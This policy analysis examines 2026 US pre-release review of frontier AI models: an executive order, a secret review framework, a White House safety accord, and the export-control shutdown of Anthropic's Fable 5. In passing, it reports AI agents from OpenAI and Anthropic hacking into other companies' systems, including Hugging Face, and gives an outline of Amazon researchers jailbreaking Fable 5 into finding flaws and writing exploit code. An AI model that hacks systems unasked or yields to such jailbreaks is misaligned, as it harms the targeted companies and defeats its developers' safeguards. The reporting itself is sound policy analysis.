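The draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government 90 days with a covered model. The consultancy EY reports that the administration shelved the draft after White House officials and industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation. The version Trump signed in June gives the government less time, which seems to be the main change.

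The difference is large for developers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and launched its successors 63 days later. A 90-day review that began with the announcement would not have finished before the model was out of date.

Thirty days is short for a government review, but far longer than AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is probably enough for hacking tests like those AISI ran on Mythos Preview, but not for slower work such as uplift trials with human participants. The lack of time for slower tests matters less while the designation depends only on cyber skills. Even so, the Congressional Research Service lists too short a review among the ways the scheme could miss dangers, along with overly narrow criteria and developers who decline to take part.

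### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is not classified, but the benchmarks and thresholds are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The next day officials went through the framework with more than ten companies. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not have been quite finished.

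The public knows the framework's contents only through people who attended the meeting or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. These criteria seem broader than the order's cyber test and might cover models that help with biological weapons.

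Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers are then less likely to judge an early, weaker version, and they can test the safeguards that customers will get. But by that point the developer has already set a launch date and probably promised it to customers, so any problem officials find will be expensive to fix.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer limits its own employees' use of it. These controls could be one of the framework's more useful parts because companies often use new models internally for some time before launch, which Nolan notes earlier governance proposals tended to overlook. A restriction that begins at launch would not have prevented a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, some of them running on an unreleased model, broke into the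 systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Officials told companies that they would not start voluntary tests of such models for the time being, according to 高. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall open weights after release. Nolan points out that it also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. However, a voluntary American scheme would hardly have attracted Alibaba or DeepSeek anyway, so the exemption mainly affects American developers of open models. Some of them are unhappy because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

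### What critics want to know

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to review without rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she proposed judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| Question | What is publicly known | What De Mooy proposes |
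|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A secret cyber threshold, and reportedly two undefined terms in the framework | Unclassified categories of capability and a stated standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rule on when the period starts or what follows it | A fixed maximum, then release unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Roughly 100 organisations in August, with no published criteria | Published criteria |
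| How can a developer object? | No known route | Written reasons, a path out of restriction, and appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing guaranteed | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

De Mooy's best precedent for publishing the threshold is export control. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Hacking skill is harder to quantify than key length, but the NSA could describe its threshold in the way AISI describes its published results, such as whether a model can take over a simulated company network, without revealing its test questions.

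Her proposal to allow release when time runs out is riskier if the agency is slow. The risk is tolerable as long as the framework covers only hosted models, because developers can withdraw them.

The lack of criteria for choosing partners also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee for early access before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it, and outsiders might never find out.

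People with different politics have complained about the secrecy. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask how it evaluates models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published, and argues that secrecy helps the large companies that have read the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter federal rules, made the same point in Nolan's report: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

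### The case for secrecy

Classifying the benchmark protects the NSA's knowledge of real attacks and makes the test harder to game. Neither reason applies to the framework, which sets out matters such as how long a review lasts and how submitted models are handled. The administration appears to have given no detailed public reason for withholding the framework.

Scott Kupor, who helps to lead the AI task force that Trump set up in the autumn, has defended the absence of fixed rules. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that then had unintended consequences. This is a fair reason to avoid detailed legislation, which Congress is slow to amend, but it hardly justifies keeping an administrative document private, since officials could publish it and revise it as often as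 they liked.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress critique, listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI's access to American models. The timetable for AI companies that the White House published in December was for a different agreement.

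### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord's text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the companies were under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

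The accord's four points call for internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its designers intend), staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems, outside audits, and an independent committee of each company's board to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Trump called the commitments "morally binding." House Speaker Mike Johnson, standing with him, called them voluntary, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

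*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force formally adopted its charter in October. The September text had no dates, but the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some with them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

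The accord adds little to the designation procedure. None of its reported terms sets a threshold for danger or lets an auditor or official delay a release. It does address models that hack without being asked to, a danger that the order's test of hacking ability leaves out. An auditor's report on that danger could help officials considering a restriction, if the company shared it with them.

Curi reports that Kupor and other officials think the accord has more force than it seems to, because audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival government oversight. A listed company that hid a damning audit from investors could indeed be in serious trouble. But securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company that disclosed the audit honestly and released the model anyway would have much less to fear.

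The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable to the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but accepts that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The order's text supports the administration's claim that the scheme is voluntary. Developers don't have to submit models, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. However, Section 3(c) is a smaller concession than it looks because, as Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute. Just Security expects that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

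Some developers also shared models with the government before anyone threatened them. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with CAISI in May. So it would be wrong to assume that fear prompted every submission since June.

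The argument that the order is not voluntary in practice rests on what officials did in June, when they forced Anthropic's models offline and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *What Should Be Done*, published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order really set up involuntary licensing and cited both events as proof. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created what it calls "de facto licensing", but sees the export order as an implicit threat behind every later request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

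These critics are persuasive that developers face pressure, but less persuasive that the order is its source. Officials acted against Anthropic under export-control law and made their request to OpenAI more than a month before the framework existed, so neither action needed Executive Order 14409. If Trump revoked the order, the government could still make the same threats, and developers would have just as much reason to listen. The order does add an official way for a nervous developer to find out early whether the government objects.

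The scheme also lacks some of the protections of ordinary licensing. Unlike a company applying for an ordinary export licence, Larch could not read the rules beforehand or appeal against a refusal. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, described the approvals to Politico as "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

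The testing looks largely voluntary, since the biggest developers had accepted something like it before the order. By October the Commerce Department was managing reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi, who did not report that any of them had received the designation. Holding a model back at the government's request looks much less voluntary, at least for a large American company with a closed model after the events of June. A developer of open-weight models can apparently still ignore the procedure.

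The best evidence would come from a developer that declined a request and launched its model anyway. No company appears to have done this since the framework took shape, so nobody outside the government knows how officials would respond.

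## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The executive order's review was voluntary, but the licence requirement, which lasted 18 days, carried criminal and civil penalties. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called it the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

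### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, were stress-testing Fable 5 that week. The researchers found a way to prompt the model past some of its safeguards and have it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

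On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took these concerns to the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting, according to Digital Today's summary of Politico's reporting. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials also consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

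Three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed. Amodei assumed there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that a specific bypass was less dangerous than one that removed all safeguards, according to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

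Accounts of Friday 12 June differ slightly. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Both accounts could be right, since officials might have talked for hours without revealing much of their evidence.

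The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic complied less than five hours later. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, according to Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

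### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws Fable 5 found were simple, minor and already known. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. If these results are right, a foreign attacker lost very little when Fable 5 went offline.

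More than a hundred security professionals signed an open letter making the same point, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) notes. The group, led by security expert Alex Stamos, complained that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside a very different one from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously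 that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

The two sides disagree less about the refusal than they seem to. Amodei declined to take the model down when officials asked, but he also asked to see more evidence, which is a reasonable request before withdrawing a product with so many users.

The dispute about severity is harder to settle. Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's demonstration was probably harmless, but not how much further the same method could have gone. The model underneath Fable 5 was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so a trick that worked on easy flaws might have worked on hard ones too. Anthropic responds that its filters deliberately block many harmless requests, and that Amazon's method got only such requests past them. This is plausible, and the government could have checked it. Axios' *How the world's top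 AI models were revived* (2026) reports that, according to a US official, the government did run its own tests, but the administration has published no results. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of the flaw.

Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of safeguards that another part had judged too weak to let any foreigner use the models.

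### Other reasons for the order

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials had complained that Anthropic gave the model to partners too close to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Concern about Chinese access would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass, when it was Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. It would also explain why officials used a law about foreigners to address a flaw that an American criminal could exploit just as easily.

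Some officials were angry with Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that they accused the company of failing to "honor" the June executive order, and that one of them said "They screwed us". It is hard to see what Anthropic had failed to honour, because the order was voluntary and its testing framework did not yet exist. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, AISI and private testers.

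Critics suspected that the order was a vendetta against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with the company for months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. However, less than two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns. Dislike of Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it may well have made officials less patient.

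### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an unusual form of export control. Exporters normally check a published list to see whether they need a licence. But the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports of civilian technology with military uses, also let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

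According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter obtained by Bloomberg that it needed an individual licence to supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

He did cite two provisions. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which concerns foreign military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use by certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The section lists the bodies it covers, such as Russia's GRU.

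Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used this section to restrict people from every foreign country, and points out that Lutnick never identified a military-intelligence use. The government might reply that the GRU could use a Canadian's account, so a narrower ban would be easy to evade. Lutnick later referred to "diversion risks", which suggests that Commerce had this concern. But the GRU could also use an American's account, and the order did not restrict Americans.

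Section 744.22 also requires BIS to review licence applications with a "presumption of denial". Lutnick's letter explained how to apply, but an application would probably have failed unless officials had already decided to relent.

The other provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls, explicitly including by informing a person that an export needs a licence, which seems to fit Lutnick's letter well. However, the power covers only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. Officials could hardly have completed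 it for Fable 5 in the three days after its launch, although they might argue that they had identified frontier AI in general earlier.

### Deemed exports and the shutdown for Americans

An export-control order can apply even when the technology never leaves the United States. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. If a company in Seattle shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa, the law treats it as if the company had sent the designs to India. Releases to American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as deemed exports.

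The deemed-export rule makes sense for designs, because a foreign engineer could remember them and take them home. Applied to an AI service, it required Anthropic to cut off foreign students, visitors and workers in the United States, along with its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might have been needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic could not cut off only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking internet connections from abroad would have missed foreign nationals inside the country. Many business customers had also built Claude models into their own software, so a request from an American company's system might come from a French employee or an automated program working for one. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that even such indirect use could count as a deemed export. Anthropic faced penalties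 for any mistake, so it shut off access for everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government intended this, and that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models altogether. This is probably right, at least about Fable 5. Officials had spent hours asking Anthropic to take the model down for everybody before they turned to a rule about foreigners. Export-control law gave them no direct way to stop Americans in the United States from using an American company's model, but it let them impose a condition that Anthropic could meet only by cutting those users off too.

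### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order's legality depends heavily on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What might count as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle the weights | Customers never receive them |
| Particular answers from the model | Foreign users who obtain controlled technical information | Lutnick's letter restricted the models and identified no controlled information |
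| Any use of the model | All foreign users | BIS has long treated hosted services as outside export controls |

Only the last reading would support the whole order. It is also the weakest legally, according to Harvard Law Review. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Fable 5's weights stayed on American servers, so when a user in Toronto sent a question, only the answer left the United States.

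Fable 5 customers also did not see the model's weights, architecture or code when they used it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines a release as an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a brief glimpse of an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access.

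The closest precedent is cloud computing, where customers use a provider's machines over the internet. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BSA (2023), the software industry's trade association, quoted this opinion when BIS was considering tighter rules on remote access to AI chips. BSA also cited a November 2014 opinion about a cloud store whose customers used software online without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). The store is much closer to Fable 5 than rented computing capacity is, because the store, like Anthropic, supplied the software as well as the machines.

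These opinions concerned ordinary cloud services, and none addressed a program that could write an attack for its user. DeButts (2014) notes that providers remain responsible for what they actually know about activity on their servers, and that a foreign national's access to controlled technology on those servers could still need a licence. Commerce could therefore argue that it was applying the old rule to a more dangerous product.

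In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The bill is decent evidence of that, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt rather than create a new power.

### Object code and distillation

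The government's best reply probably rests on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This lets a competitor gain many of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that in June Anthropic accused China's Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Commerce could argue that a company that describes its model's answers as a means of copying its technology can hardly claim that they transfer none.

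Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to the reverse engineering of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer converts it into object code, which it can run but people can barely understand. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code. Yet the deemed-export rule covers "source code (but not object code)". If the chance of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

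The comparison is a good one for foreign nationals inside the United States. It helps less with users abroad, because the exclusion of object code applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country can still be an export. For those users, Anthropic would have to argue mainly that neither the model nor its code ever left the country.

The distillation argument also does not justify such a broad order. It might support a limit on customers who send millions of suspicious queries, but it is a weak reason to cut off a Canadian programmer who asks for help with a contract database. The argument has little to do with Amazon's report, since getting a model to find software flaws is not the same as copying the model. The argument fits the suspicions about Chinese access better.

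Other legal routes looked no easier. The Biden administration had put the weights of some advanced models on the export-control list, but Trump's BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers already reach some cloud services for Russia, but they rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials". Harvard Law Review treats that protection as a reason for the government to prefer export-control law. However, controls under section 4817, which Lutnick cited, cannot cover anything described in the part of the sanctions statute that contains this protection. If a court found that a model's answers were informational materials, Commerce could not rely on section 4817 to restrict them.

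A court might not have upheld the government's reading that using a hosted model is an export. Under that reading, every American AI company exports technology whenever a foreigner asks its chatbot a question, and BIS could require a licence for any of those models by private letter.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose, took these arguments to court. It makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have affected them even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC.

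Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond what the export-control statute allows, that access to a hosted model is not a release of technology, and that the model and its answers are informational materials. It asked the judge to set aside the order and said it would seek an injunction suspending the order in the meantime. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would keep advancing while it waited.

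Anthropic did not join the case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Anthropic had practical reasons to prefer negotiation. It was in daily talks with the officials who could restore its products, and it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The case ended without a ruling on that question or on whether access counts as an export.

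### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, three days after the shutdown, and talks continued for two weeks. On Friday 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order. In a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, he allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for these trusted partners, but he did not mention Fable 5.

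The government first released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. There was some logic to this, because Mythos 5 went to a known group of organisations, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But the final policy had little to do with nationality. The exemption covered the foreign employees of every listed organisation and Anthropic's own foreign staff, so a French engineer at a listed bank could use Mythos 5 before the American public could use Fable 5.

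On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Some reports give the episode's length as 19 or 20 days because they count to the return of public access or include both the first and last days.

Lutnick attached conditions, and 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. According to the Atlantic Council, Mythos 5 was to remain limited to approved US organisations. Lutnick said on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law required Anthropic to get approval for a model.

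Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for government tests.

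Most of these promises concern future models, and a company could keep them all while Fable 5 still had the flaw that supposedly made it too dangerous. The new classifier addresses the flaw directly, but according to Anthropic the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. This makes it hard to tell whether the government restored access because the danger had passed or because Anthropic had agreed to cooperate. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

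### Speed, evidence and precedent

The government can act very quickly against a hosted model. The worldwide shutdown came less than two days after Jassy's warning, and that speed would be valuable if criminals were about to use a model against hospitals or power grids. Reversing the decision took 18 days, during which people with no connection to the danger had no access, including AISI researchers who had been in the middle of testing the models.

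The Atlantic Council wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. That would not have shortened this episode. Its other main proposal, which would have made more difference, would require officials to write down their finding of broad, ongoing harm before acting and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Officials would then have had to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, which stayed online.

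The four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick much the same thing on 18 June. They asked whether the capability was unique to one model, whether Commerce had tested other models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and they requested answers by 26 June. Commerce appears to have published no answers, so other developers still have no official account of what went wrong.

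Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people could discover them. Amazon's finding would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score fairly high on the other two, because the method seems to have required little more than asking the model to review some code. With a scale like this, the two sides would still have argued, but they could have seen where they disagreed and discussed how far the method could go, which matters much more than whether to call it a jailbreak.

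Officials might also have found a milder remedy, such as asking Anthropic to tighten its filters for a few weeks and accept more false alarms, which is roughly what the company ended up doing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the lack of any proportionate response between those extremes.

The order may have made companies more reluctant to report problems. Amazon raised a concern about a partner's product, and the government took the product off the market the next day. Other companies that find a flaw may now prefer to tell the developer privately, and developers may share less with government testers. The Atlantic Council therefore suggests that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

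Foreign customers also learned that the American government could cut off their access overnight. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate". If many follow that advice, a similar order in future will restrict fewer of the people it is meant to stop.

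## Constitutional and procedural limits on a US designation

Legion dropped its case once the government lifted the June order, so no court seems to have decided whether officials may keep a frontier model from the public because it is dangerous. A challenger could argue that a designation restricts speech, that Congress never granted the power, or that officials acted without fair procedure. The argument that Congress never granted the power is probably the strongest against an order like the one in June. Congress could remove that objection by passing a statute, and a court would then examine the speech and procedure arguments more closely.

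### Getting the case before a judge

Courts usually review an agency's action only when it is final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. An NSA finding that Larch's model was a covered frontier model would probably fail this test because it would not oblige Larch to do anything.

Informal requests are harder to classify as final action. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, treated a social media post by Pete Hegseth as final action because it told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately. A polite request to limit GPT-5.6 gives a judge much less to review. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats against businesses to suppress speech, but a developer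 would have to prove that officials had made a threat. The Cato Institute considers informal requests worse in some ways than a formal licence, because companies can hardly dispute a decision that officials never formally made.

An export-control order has legal consequences, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law that lets courts overturn badly reasoned agency decisions. A challenger would have to show that officials acted entirely outside the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they reasoned badly.

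### Whether weights and answers are speech

The closest First Amendment precedents on software come from cases about encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on that speech.

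*Bernstein* has limited force as a precedent. The panel did not hold that all software is speech, and it did not extend protection to object code. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous models, therefore treats *Bernstein* as persuasive but not binding.

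In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor, had wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. The court added that judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. The decision is still binding precedent in the circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program that unlocked DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it.

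Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write training code in a readable language and discuss it with each other. The weights are trillions of parameters that nobody discusses individually, and they serve as instructions to a machine, much like object code. Critics of regulation reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can neatly separate what it does from what it expresses. The distinction between algorithms and weights seems sound for now, but it might weaken as researchers learn to read more of what the weights contain.

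The answers have a better claim to protection. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, but think a person who uses one to write something is still speaking. Listeners also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive political propaganda, even though it came from abroad. A Fable 5 customer could similarly claim a right to receive the model's answers. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

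The test a court applied would depend heavily on the danger officials had identified. If they restricted a model because it could break into computers, they would be regulating mainly what it does. The court in *Junger* pointed to intermediate scrutiny for such rules, which asks whether a rule serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. If they restricted a model because it could tell someone how to make a pathogen, the harm would come through information that a person reads, and a ban aimed at that information looks more like censorship. The government could still win such a case, but it would probably have to meet a stricter test.

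### Prior restraint

If the First Amendment applies, a ban on release looks like a prior restraint, because it stops expression before anyone hears it. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish a direct ban on publishing, which they call a classic prior restraint, from a licensing system, which they call an administrative one. They expect courts to treat limits on hosted access or on publishing weights as administrative restraints, and to uphold them more readily than classic ones.

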